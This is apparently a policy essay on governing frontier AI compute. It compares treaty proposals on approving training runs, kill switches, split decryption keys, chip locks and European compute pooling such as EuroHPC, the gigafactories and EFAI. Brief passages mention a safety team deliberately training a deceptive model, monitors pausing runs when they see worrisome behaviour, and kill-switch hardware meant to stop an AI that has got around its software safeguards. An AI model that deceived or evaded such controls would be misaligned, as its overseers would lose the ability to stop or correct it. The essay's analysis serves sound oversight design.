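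The safety team shows why good intentions can't be the only test either, because it wants to create the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent. An exception for "safety evaluations" might not cover this work, since evaluations usually test models that already exist. Even if both inspectors consented, the technical body could pause the run when monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Deception would be a reason to pause it, even though that is the result the experiment is meant to produce.

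A better clause would make the team's permission depend on containment. It could state which ability the team may produce and how strong it may become, where the weights will be kept, who can use them and when the team must delete them. Monitors would then pause the run if the model exceeded the agreed level, rather than at the first sign of deception. For the university, the treaty could set a numerical threshold that triggers review, list the only grounds for refusal, and require inspectors to decide by a deadline and give their reasons in writing. Inspectors would still use judgement, but the university could see what they had judged.

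Forethought's draft also judges very large outside runs by more than their size, checking that they won't produce a model able to "meaningfully automate" AI research. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP would probably be of some use for such research. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some technology companies were already crediting AI with a substantial fraction of their code. The result of the check would therefore depend on the word "meaningfully", which the draft doesn't define. A named test and a passing score, which could be revised by a vote, would give the company a definite standard to meet.

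### Scientists, member states or shareholders

No proposal in the table clearly gives independent scientists the final say. Scientists only advise in the proposals that give them a role. Governments would make the largest decisions in the Centre's and Forethought's designs. In Bostrom's model, shareholders would leave decisions about individual runs to managers.

Whether the drug model or the deceptive model gets machines first could depend on who decides. The Centre for Future Generations asks whether a programme would happen without its help. Drug companies have money and their own reasons to build molecule-design models, so an expert panel might turn the university down and recommend the safety team. A board of politicians would find the drug model easier to defend at home, particularly if a newspaper learned that the alternative was a model designed to deceive. Shareholders would probably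 also prefer the drug model, because they could sell its results. The two inspectors in the MIRI agreement wouldn't have to rank the projects. They could approve both, but each team would then have to find its own chips.

For this reason, it would help to separate two questions that the proposals mostly treat as one. The first is what a run might produce and how likely it is to fail, which experts are better placed to judge. The second is whether a given risk is acceptable, a political question that scientists have no special right to answer for everyone else. A charter could require experts to publish an opinion on the first question before governments vote on the second, and require governments to give reasons if they disregard it. The Centre's Scaling and Deployment Board comes fairly close to this.

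The Centre's founders could define the "significant" scaling decisions that go to the member states as those about runs that would use more than a tenth of the Centre's annual computing capacity. By a rough calculation, the planned cluster, which equals about 900,000 H100s, could perform a little over 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed. The developers' run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would use 44% of that, so it would go to the member states. It would take the whole cluster for more than five months, or about seven if a quarter of the machines stayed reserved for foundational research. The company's run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 1% of the year's compute, so the leadership would decide on it.

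That rule would protect the budget but miss small runs that are dangerous for other reasons. The deceptive model, for example, would need only about a hundred-thousandth of the year's compute. The Centre could also have the member states vote on any run in its upper security tier, since its leadership already has to assign each run a tier. The leadership could still avoid a vote by choosing the lower tier, so someone outside the leadership should be able to challenge the classification.

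Abecassis and colleagues leave nearly all of this to the founders of the partnership they propose, but one of their notes suggests a partial answer. They expect members to coordinate the most demanding training across borders while individual sites run specialised fine-tuning independently. The university might therefore need only the consent of whoever runs the nearest computer. If Germany operated that machine, German officials could approve the drug model without consulting the other members, even though the partnership had helped pay for the machine. The founders would need to state what share of each site's computing time belongs to the partnership and what share its owner may give away.

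For the largest run, the default decision when safety is unclear may matter more than who sits on the board. Nobody can yet predict reliably what such a model will be able to do, so the decision-makers will probably have poor evidence. Under both Belfield's plan and MAGIC's, developers would be expected to show that going ahead is safe. Forethought's draft requires a responsible scaling policy but doesn't specify who would check that a run complied with it, or what would happen if compliance was unclear. In that case, a simple majority could apparently approve the run. Adding a sentence that puts the burden of proof on the developers would change the outcome in the cases where people are most likely to disagree.

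The last column of the table is the emptiest. Belfield's regulator would at least be subject to the courts. Scher and colleagues include a dispute process, but they describe it as a way for states to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions" against one another, so the university would probably have to persuade its government to take up the case. A government might not use diplomatic goodwill on one drug model. A second expert panel could reconsider refusals without involving diplomats. The run would stay on hold until the panel had finished, so that applicants couldn't benefit from the delay.

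### Permission to train and permission to use

The defence ministry does not want to train anything, so a rule about training runs would not affect its request. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and focus controls on the creation of new ones, partly because this is less intrusive. Inspectors can often tell training from ordinary use by the fast connections that training needs between chips, but they would have to read a ministry's questions to find out what it was asking a model. Military data centres could receive lighter checks, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors.

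That approach makes sense as long as existing models can't do catastrophic harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can, governments would have to control its use as well. Their agreement therefore depends on countries signing it early. A ministry that already had a model that was very capable at cyberattacks would keep it, and a ban on training a successor might make the old one more valuable.

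The other designs have some control over a model after training, but mostly over its release and much less over what each user does with it. Once Forethought's members had voted to deploy a model, the ministry would apparently not need separate permission to use it for cyber operations. If the Centre had published a model's weights, the ministry could also download them without telling anybody, and so could an enemy's ministry.

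Under Forethought's proposal, countries in good standing would receive commitments that nobody would use the project's AI to violate national sovereignty or persecute people. The summary protects the sovereignty of those countries, while the draft treaty refers to the sovereignty of "any country". The ministry could plausibly use the model against a state that had broken the rules under the summary's wording, but probably not under the treaty's. Neither version specifies whether a cyber operation in self-defence counts as a violation, or who would decide.

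Abecassis and colleagues, by contrast, list stronger military capabilities among the benefits of their partnership, so they would presumably want the ministry to get access. But they leave licensing to the founding members, who may not agree. Switzerland, which the Centre names as a natural founder of its own laboratory, is neutral and might object if a British or French ministry planned an attack with a model that Swiss taxpayers had helped to fund.

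The founders could settle much of this with a list of uses. They might allow logistics and the defence of a member's own networks without a vote, require two-thirds approval for offensive cyber operations, and prohibit some uses entirely. The 1971 Intelsat agreement set a precedent by excluding military purposes from the specialised services members could request. A government could also see from the list what it was buying before it paid.

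Such a list would be easiest to apply if the model stayed on the consortium's machines, where staff could record users' requests. A defence ministry would have good reason to refuse, because the record would contain its war plans. It would ask instead for a copy of the weights to run in its own building. If the consortium agreed, it would have to rely on the ministry's own account of how it used them.

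## Whether voting rules and technical locks could bind the country that hosts the computers

A defence ministry with its own copy of a model could ignore the consortium's list of permitted uses, and the government whose territory holds the data centres could ignore the whole charter. If four allied founders of "Intelsat for AGI" voted against deploying a new model, their votes would be enough to block it, according to the plan's summary. But an American president who believed a rival was only weeks behind could order the engineers in Texas to deploy it anyway and post marshals at the gate. The allies would have no police in Texas to enforce the vote.

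A host could also act without entering the data centre, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The consortium would also have to work closely with the host's security services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. The agencies best able to protect a data centre in Texas from foreign spies would also be the ones that could most easily seize it.

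### Safeguards for nine founders

Forethought's plan guards against an American takeover by putting half the compute abroad and adding two technical safeguards. The leaders of every founding member could use the data centres' kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt the model. MacAskill proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". Of these measures, the draft treaty includes only the division of sites, and it would let a single ally host the entire foreign half.

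Six of the United States' eight partners could unlock the model over Washington's objection and run it on the machines abroad. Any four founders could keep it locked. This arrangement gives the allies more power than the voting rules do. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone with its 52%, but if carrying out the decision required decrypting the model, it would still need five allies to supply their parts of the key.

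The kill switches depart even further from the voting rules, because the plan's wording seems to let each founder use them alone. New Zealand would hold about 2% of the equity if the allies split their share evenly, yet it could halt a training run that the other eight founders wanted. Nine switches would also give hackers nine governments to attack. If each government had a 1% chance a year of triggering a shutdown by mistake or through a break-in, the project would have almost a 9% chance of at least one shutdown each year.

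Requiring several founders to act together would reduce both problems:

| Founders needed to stop the machines | Could one ally stop them? | Could the allies stop them without the United States? | Allies the United States must keep on its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | All 8 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 5 |
| 9 | No | No | None |

Four is the natural choice, because it matches the number of founders who could block a major decision under the summary.

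Forethought's fallback would let each founder destroy only its own chips. New Zealand could do little damage this way, but the allies could not do much together either. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their equity, the United States would still have 78% of the original total after every ally had destroyed its share.

### How to divide a key among countries

Forethought suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method from 1979. The project would probably divide the key that decrypts the weights instead, because each share is as long as the secret and a large model takes up terabytes.

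Here is a version in which any two of three countries can recover a secret number, 42. The person who divides it picks a random number, 58, and does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by 97. Country number *x* receives the remainder of 42 + 58*x*:

- Canada (*x* = 1) gets 3, the remainder of 100.
- Japan (*x* = 2) gets 61, the remainder of 158.
- The Netherlands (*x* = 3) gets 22, the remainder of 216.

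If Canada and Japan cooperate, they subtract 3 from 61 to find the random number, 58. They then subtract 58 from Canada's 3, which gives −55, and add 97 to get the secret, 42. Canada alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 96 there is exactly one random number that would have given Canada a 3.

To require six of nine founders, the project would use five random numbers and a longer formula:

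part = secret + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Anyone holding six parts can solve for the six unknowns and recover the secret. With only five, every possible secret is equally likely, so no amount of computing power can reveal the right one.

Encrypting the weights still leaves the host two ways to gain lasting access to them. Training produces the weights in usable form on the training cluster, so if that cluster is in Texas, the host could copy them before anyone encrypts them. Later, when six founders send their parts of the key to a machine in Texas so that it can run the model, whoever controls the machine can try to keep the key. If that worked, the founders could no longer withdraw their consent.

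### Requiring several countries to start a computer

Multiparty control would require every party to consent to each run. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, each party can sign a proposed workload with its own private key, which it never has to hand over, and the chips start work only after checking that every party has signed. Belfield suggests building the same feature into new chips to control whether frontier training runs can start.

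Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it. It could stop one country from acting recklessly, but it would also give each party with a veto enormous power. The parties would need to know enough about a run to judge it, which could expose commercial or military secrets. Cryptographic proofs may help by confirming facts about the run, such as its size, without revealing the code.

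A precedent for such technical locks is the permissive action link, a coded lock on nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American warheads in Europe, partly so that the host countries' forces could not use the weapons without American permission. A lock can therefore constrain a host country. But American soldiers also guarded those warheads, whereas a consortium member such as New Zealand would have no soldiers at a data centre in Texas.

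A host country's physical control of the computers also weakens kill switches. The simplest kind, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), cuts the main and backup power, but a host can guard the power supply. Forzani's Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), presents a hardware module that shuts down or slows AI chips when an outside monitor sends it a short encrypted message. The module is meant to work even if an AI system has got around its software safeguards, but a host government could block the message.

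A host would find it harder to defeat a switch like the one Bostrom suggests, which stops the machines when messages no longer arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each AI chip. Each circuit produces a random number, which the authorising parties sign to create a licence. The licence permits a certain amount of work, and when that runs out, the circuit stops doing an essential job, such as routing data. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuitry.

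Petrie's main concern is a secret private project with a billion dollars. He treats a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them as a more ambitious threat, and a consortium would face that threat from its host. Licences would also need to last for days, so that a broken network connection didn't stop the machines. A host that seized the machines just after a renewal could use them until the licences ran out. If it copied the weights in that time, it could carry on with ordinary chips without these locks.

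A member could also use locks of this kind against the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement in which several states must all sign any change to the chips' rules, and the rules expire after perhaps three months. One state could then threaten to stop everyone's machines by refusing to sign. The paper proposes letting a majority extend the existing rules. With nine founders, five could keep the machines running even if New Zealand or the United States refused.

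The remedy doesn't cover a state that has secretly learned to break the locks. That state could veto any change to the rules, leaving the others bound by them while its own chips ran without restriction. If the host were that state, it would be stronger with the locks in place than without them.

### What the hardware could withstand in 2026

Commercial chips can already hide a model from the people who run the data centre, using a method called confidential computing. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it protects the weights in memory and as they move between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The hardware also produces a signed report of the software it has loaded. Founders could check this report before sending their parts of the key, and withhold them if the software had been altered to copy the key.

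This would slow the project very little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for running a model with 8 billion weights, and almost none for one with 70 billion. But it also explains that the slowdown is so small partly because the designers gave up resistance to physical attack, so customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. A host country that has seized the building can open the machines. The signed reports also depend on the manufacturer, and since Nvidia is American, the US government might be able to force it to vouch for altered software.

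Several parties can run a model together without ever assembling its weights, with each party computing on its own part. This is still far too slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first test on a model with 7 billion weights took about five minutes per token, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. Newer methods are still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing. The first test also assumed that all three parties would follow the protocol, even if they tried to learn one another's secrets.

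Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, found a way to keep a model divided with much less overhead. They split it into consecutive stages and gave each participant only one. At regular intervals, the system multiplies some of the weights in neighbouring stages by a random matrix and its inverse. The two cancel out when the stages run together, but a stage copied before a change won't fit one copied after it. Making this change every 30 seconds added 3% to the response time. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set of stages needed at least 60% of the text required to train the model from scratch.

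The largest model tested had only about a billion weights. The method also assumes that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the machines, but the United States would host half of them and might have a copy of every stage at the same time. The consortium could prevent this by always keeping one stage abroad. Every answer and every training step would then depend on a connection to another country.

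In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks or restricts the chip's work. Tampering would erase the secrets inside and could permanently disable the chip. They are confident that some version of this is possible, but expect it will take several years to develop physical security that can resist tampering by states.

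In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a sealed module that would store the weights and do all the calculations that use them. They cite leading firms' estimates that resistance to tampering by states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. Some of them work for companies that could profit from their recommendations, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Even a perfect module would only run finished models, so it would not protect weights during training. A host could also train an imitation on the module's answers.

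Many designers aim for chips that reveal tampering, because they doubt that any chip can resist a state indefinitely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with nuclear inspection, which is meant to ensure that cheating leaves evidence. Such evidence would help against a host that cheats secretly and fears discovery, but not against a president who openly posts marshals at the gate.

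### Training a replacement

A host might not need to break the locks if it could train the model again. Epoch AI's and Stanford HAI's figures together imply that the United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents. If the government took over five million of them, it could in principle repeat a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in about a month. In practice the run would take longer, because the chips are spread across many sites. The government could probably find people who knew how to do it at the American companies that the project had hired as contractors.

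The consortium could keep some methods from its contractors, or split the work among teams in different countries. Either measure would slow its research, and any engineer who understood the whole process could still help the host repeat it. A lock on the weights therefore protects the allies only until the host can build an equivalent model.

### Suppliers, other sites and legal immunity

The locks wouldn't have to be perfect if the host expected to lose by breaking the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a simple model of this choice for two rival powers. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, the state gains by breaking it when:

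value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the state needs a better than 74% chance of winning for racing to be worthwhile. If the chance of catastrophe is one in three, even certain victory would not make racing the better choice. A host that seized half of a joint cluster might well estimate its chances of winning at more than 74%, because its partners would lose the machines it gained. The allies therefore need a way to make seizure less rewarding.

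The other members' strongest threat is to stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment. This would leave American companies short of chips. It would also make it harder for Washington to produce new chips without locks, which Petrie and colleagues identify as a way for a chipmaking state to leave such an agreement. But a supply cut would take effect slowly, because installed chips last about four years on average and the United States has millions without any of these locks. The threat would therefore do much less to deter a host that thought it was weeks from a decisive lead than one that expected to need new chips for years.

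With half the machines abroad, the allies could still run the model after a seizure, but only if they had the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly advises countries to keep the weights of openly published models, and the capacity to run them, instead of relying on continued access. A complete, usable copy in Canada or Japan would protect the allies well, but it would also let that country use the model without anyone's permission, which dividing the key was meant to prevent.

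Locating a data centre abroad doesn't guarantee foreign control either. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. If American companies operated the same share of the project's foreign half, about 74% of the project's total compute would be within reach of American law. The treaty could avoid this by requiring local operators.

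Legal immunity for the organisation is another possible protection. Switzerland has recognised CERN's premises as inviolable since 1955, so Swiss officials can't enter without permission. The draft AGI treaty has no such clause. Adding one would give staff in Texas a legal reason to refuse an order and let the project ask a court for protection.

American courts have sometimes upheld obligations of this kind. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the United Nations in New York, despite America's headquarters agreement with the UN. A federal judge refused to close the mission because Congress had not made clear that it meant to break the agreement, but a future law could state that intention explicitly. The president can also withdraw the immunities that a 1945 law gives international organisations, so the AGI project would need its immunities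 written into the treaty. Immunity would probably work best against a hesitant government or an official who had exceeded their authority. A government might also expect to gain a great deal from seizing AGI, whereas Switzerland has never had much to gain from seizing a particle accelerator.

### A test with the host as the attacker

The founders could test how well the locks work by letting the host's own experts attack them. They would build a cluster of several thousand locked chips and load a large model onto it. American intelligence agencies would then have a year, with access to the building, the complete designs and Nvidia's cooperation, to try to extract a usable copy of the weights and to keep the cluster running after four of the nine founders had stopped signing licences.

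Private security firms could not replace the agencies because, according to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states. But an American agency that found a flaw would have a reason to keep it secret, so British, Dutch and Japanese teams would need to attack the same machines independently. The founders would also have to choose the chips at random from the production line and take some apart to check for backdoors. They should also test how the machines handle ordinary failures, such as a lost key or a week without a network connection.

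If any team succeeded within a few weeks, the allies would know that the locks could not bind the host. If every team failed for a year, the locks would probably last longer than the host would need to train a replacement, which is the most any lock on the weights can achieve. Nobody can yet test the strongest designs, Petrie's security circuits and the sealed module of Gekker and colleagues, because they are still proposals.

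## Whether governments will pool enough compute: the evidence from Europe

Kill switches and divided keys are useful only if governments first pay for a shared cluster. European countries have shared supercomputers since 2018 through EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, the type of body that the Centre for Future Generations' legal advisers favoured for a "CERN for AI". In July 2026 the EU invited companies to bid for subsidies to build much larger data centres, and in December seven governments launched a joint AI laboratory. These arrangements show roughly how much control European governments have been willing to give up.

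### How EuroHPC divides a supercomputer

EuroHPC's members are the EU, more than thirty countries and a few industry associations. Under the 2021 regulation that governs it, the EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and receives a matching share of the computing time. The countries that paid for the rest divide the remaining time in proportion to their contributions, and each decides how to use its part.

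Germany's Jupiter supercomputer cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. EuroHPC therefore gives out about half of Jupiter's time to applicants from across Europe, while German institutions give out the other half under their own rules. EuroHPC owns the machine, but staff at the Jülich research centre operate it.

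This formula would give German researchers and the partnership separate hours on Jupiter, which would settle who has priority there, a question Abecassis and colleagues leave open. It also means that Germany has pooled only the half of Jupiter that other Europeans paid for.

The European Commission has half the votes on EuroHPC's Governing Board, the participating countries share the other half, and the industry associations have none. On general matters the countries have equal votes and a decision needs 75% of all votes, so the Commission needs the support of at least half of the countries. On some decisions about the machines, a country's votes depend on what it contributed. The Commission's 50% is close to the 52% that the United States would hold under MacAskill's draft treaty, but EuroHPC's higher threshold stops the Commission from deciding general matters alone.

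### How an applicant gets machine time

The board sets the rules for access, but others decide individual requests. Suppose a university wants to train the 10^23 FLOP drug-discovery model, which needs about 70,000 GPU-hours on H100s (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The university must be in the EU or another country participating in the relevant EU programme, and the regulation reserves the machines mainly for civilian work.

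A university answers an open call from EuroHPC, naming the machine it wants and estimating the hours it needs. Staff at the computing centre check that the software will run there. Independent scientists score the proposal on its excellence, its likely impact and the quality of the plan, and a panel ranks it against the others. EuroHPC then awards time, which is free for publicly funded researchers, until the call's allocation runs out.

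Small companies can get computing time faster through the AI Factories, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes as hubs that use EuroHPC's supercomputers to develop trustworthy generative AI. When EuroHPC opened this route in 2025, a beginner could ask for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and a more experienced firm for up to 50,000, and both could expect an answer within days. Larger requests went to expert reviewers. Companies have to pay for commercial use, which is limited to a fifth of the EU's share of computing time.

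Scientists therefore have more influence over individual projects at EuroHPC than under any of the AGI proposals. EuroHPC's review system works partly because each request is small. A general-purpose model of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the EU's entire half of Jupiter for about eight months, so a panel that approved it would have to turn away nearly everyone else. Reviewers also mainly judge whether the science is good, and would be less able to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The scoring has no compute threshold that would refer such a model to anyone else for review.

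EuroHPC has at least shown that countries will let foreigners use machines on their territory. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Canadian researchers and start-ups recently gained access to Jupiter and the other EU-funded supercomputers. It adds that Europe and Canada together can't match the data centres under construction in the United States.

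### The gigafactories

In February 2025, von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" and called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris action summit*). She said it would let all of Europe's scientists and companies, including small ones, develop very large models.

The call for bids followed in July 2026. The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion for as many as seven gigafactories and expect at least €20 billion from private investors, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Bidding closed on 12 November. EuroHPC is managing the evaluation and should announce the winners by early 2027. They would start building in 2027 and open within 18 months of signing their contracts. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories'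 to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that they would open by mid-2028.

McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that each site should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the EU's current data centres. Seven such sites would hold 700,000 chips. If these were like the chips in the "CERN for AI" plan, they would equal about 1.6 million H100s, or 9% of Stanford HAI's figure for world capacity at roughly the end of 2025. But if world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about twenty times as large by mid-2028, and the seven sites will have about 0.5% of it.

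The €30 billion may not pay for seven sites. Juijn and colleagues budgeted €24.5 billion for 400,000 chips, including buildings and connections, or about €61,000 per chip. At that price, the 700,000 chips for seven sites would cost €43 billion, and €30 billion would pay for slightly fewer than five. Private investors would have to supply €33 billion instead of €20 billion, unless the equipment has become cheaper since 2024.

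The €20 billion for the gigafactories is not certain either. The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, a wider plan to raise €200 billion, and *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, reports difficulty finding out who would pay. EU officials declined to discuss their progress. A spokesperson pointed to a €150 billion pledge from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of about 70 companies led by an American venture capital firm, but the group gave no details except that investors "stand ready".

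Governments have made more definite commitments. The EU is providing €5 billion and 18 member states are taking part, according to Loupia's *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026). If those states split the other €5 billion equally, each would pay about €280 million. France, the EU's second-largest economy, plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

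### Who will control the new machines

Companies will lead the gigafactories. Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026) reports that the bidders are consortia, which may include public bodies and investors, and that Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, are competing for contracts. A gigafactory can be in one country or spread over several. EUbusiness lists start-ups, larger companies, universities and public authorities as intended users, and reports that the AI developed there will follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics.

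The contracts that the winners sign in 2027 will probably have to settle which of the intended users goes first when they all want the same chips. They would set how many hours the public money buys and at what price, and whether a government can reserve a large block at once. In October 2025 the Commission announced that it would spend €600 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, on computing power for science, including time on the gigafactories. When buying that time, the Commission would be a customer of the gigafactories, with much less say than it has at EuroHPC.

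Governments could ask for more computing time. Under EuroHPC's formula, contributing €10 billion of the €30 billion would entitle them to a third of the time, equivalent to 233,000 chips. That is more than half the number in the planned "CERN for AI", but it would be spread over seven sites, with only about 33,000 chips at each. A public laboratory using a third of one site could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days, but a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take 21 months even with the whole site. Governments that wanted a frontier laboratory would do better to exchange their third of every site for full control of two, though five of the seven host regions would then have paid for machines that their own researchers could not use.

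### RAISE

In February 2025 the European Commission promised to set up the European AI Research Council that von der Leyen had proposed (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025). The nearest equivalent so far is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched the RAISE pilot on 3 November 2025 to help scientists use AI on problems such as cancer treatment and earthquake prediction (EOC, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’*).

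RAISE is a "virtual institute", a network without a central laboratory. It started with €107 million from Horizon Europe, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. The full sum would buy about 1,600 superchips at the price Juijn and colleagues assumed, leaving nothing for staff or electricity. The network can help researchers find data and collaborators, but it can't train a frontier model on that budget.

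Dublin hosted a summit on RAISE on 15 October 2026. Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle : l’Europe lance RAISE pour ne pas décrocher en science* (2026) reports a goal of more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The Commission had set the same target a year earlier for all of Horizon Europe's AI spending, so the figure probably isn't a budget for RAISE itself. If so, most of the money would go to separate research projects across Europe, whose teams might never use a shared machine.

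### The European Future AI Lab

The laboratory EFAI, officially the European Future AI Initiative but called the European Future AI Lab in some reports, comes closest to the proposals for a shared developer. European governments launched it on 2 December. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists seven founding countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland), which are working with the European Commission. They plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment in one research laboratory.

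EFAI will be a non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027. That would be four to seven months after EFAI's launch. Intelsat took about as long to put its first satellite into orbit, but EFAI can begin on existing computers.

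The laboratory will study new designs for AI, such as models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). Le Fil IA, which uses AI to summarise other outlets' articles, also gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year. This figure needs confirmation from a better source, but it is plausible. It would keep about 11,400 chips busy all year, almost as many as the 12,000 in the EU's half of Jupiter.

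Running H100-class chips for 100 million chip-hours a year would provide about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP annually. With that, EFAI could repeat GPT-4's training run about seven times a year, or train one 10^26 FLOP model in eight months. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take 35 years. EFAI would have plenty of compute to test new ideas on small and medium-sized models, but far too little to compete at the frontier if one of the ideas worked.

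The governments also have to find computing time for EFAI. Scientists such as climate modellers and chemists already use the existing supercomputers, so the time would have to come from them or from new machines. If it came from the EU's share of the existing machines, researchers in countries outside the seven, such as Spain, would lose time to a laboratory their government had not joined. If it came from national shares, each founder would give up time it now controls, which would be stronger evidence of a willingness to pool compute.

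Paperjam's *IA* reports that each state's exact commitment has not yet been settled. Private funding of €800 million, out of a total of more than €1 billion, suggests a public contribution of roughly €200 million. At a market price of $2 an hour, 100 million GPU-hours would be worth about €175 million, so the public contribution would cover little more than one year of computing. Either the governments value their hours at less than the market price, or the published sums don't cover the same period.

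It is also unclear who will own the laboratory, which machines it will use and who will choose its projects. EFAI has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). But someone else will presumably make the decisions. Companies would supply most of the money and states most of the computers, so both could reasonably claim the right to choose the projects.

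EFAI seems to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026 as the world's best-funded non-profit AI project. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed that plan but warned that its founders still had to decide how to share resources, protect sensitive work and choose a leader. It advised them not to make decisions by consensus. It also noted that some projects take much longer than others to prove their worth, so a panel that moves chips to whatever is succeeding may deprive a slower but better project of compute.

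If EFAI is the same project, it launched at least eight months late. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost more than doubled during the delay. The number of founding countries rose from two to seven over the same period. The negotiators may have gained partners by taking longer, as the designers of almost any consortium would have to.

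Under the earlier initiative's plan, companies would take over successful work once private investors were ready to pay for it. If EFAI keeps that policy, governments would control the cheap early experiments but lose control when a method was ready for a very large training run. A company would then make the decisions about thresholds, halting a run and releasing the weights.

### How the sums compare

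Brookings' figures imply average spending of $140 billion in 2026 for each of the five big American companies, or about €123 billion at the exchange rate McNeil used. The table shows how long a company spending at that rate would take to match each European sum.

| Project | Sum | Who pays | Time for the average company to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | EU | 8 hours |
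| EFAI, initial funding | Over €1 billion | Mostly companies | 3 days |
| Gigafactories, public part | Up to €10 billion | EU and member states | 1 month |
| Gigafactories, total | About €30 billion | Two-thirds private | 3 months |
| Proposed "CERN for AI" | €31.5 billion | Mostly public | 3 months |

The comparison somewhat overstates the gap in research, because much of the companies' spending goes on data centres that serve paying customers, which a laboratory that only develops new methods doesn't need. Even so, EFAI's initial funding is about 3% of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its laboratory, and if the figure in Le Fil IA is right, EFAI has less than a thirtieth as many chips.

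The total for the gigafactories is almost the same as the €30–35 billion that the Centre sought for a "CERN for AI", so Europe may be able to raise that much. But the investors who provide two-thirds of the gigafactory funding will expect a return and will own much of what they pay for. The Centre's plan would have put the money into one institution, while the EU has divided the same functions among seven industry-led sites, a virtual institute and a small laboratory, each with its own management.

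### A first step, or control kept at home?

An optimist would point out that CERN also built smaller machines before its larger ones. Through EuroHPC, governments have learned to buy computers together, divide the time and accept decisions by foreign reviewers. EFAI would go further by giving one team a large part of that time. If the team did good work, EFAI's members could buy hours on the gigafactories from 2028 and admit more countries, as EuroHPC admitted Canada. Governments seldom commit €30 billion to an institution that has never produced anything, so a cheap trial is a sensible way to begin.

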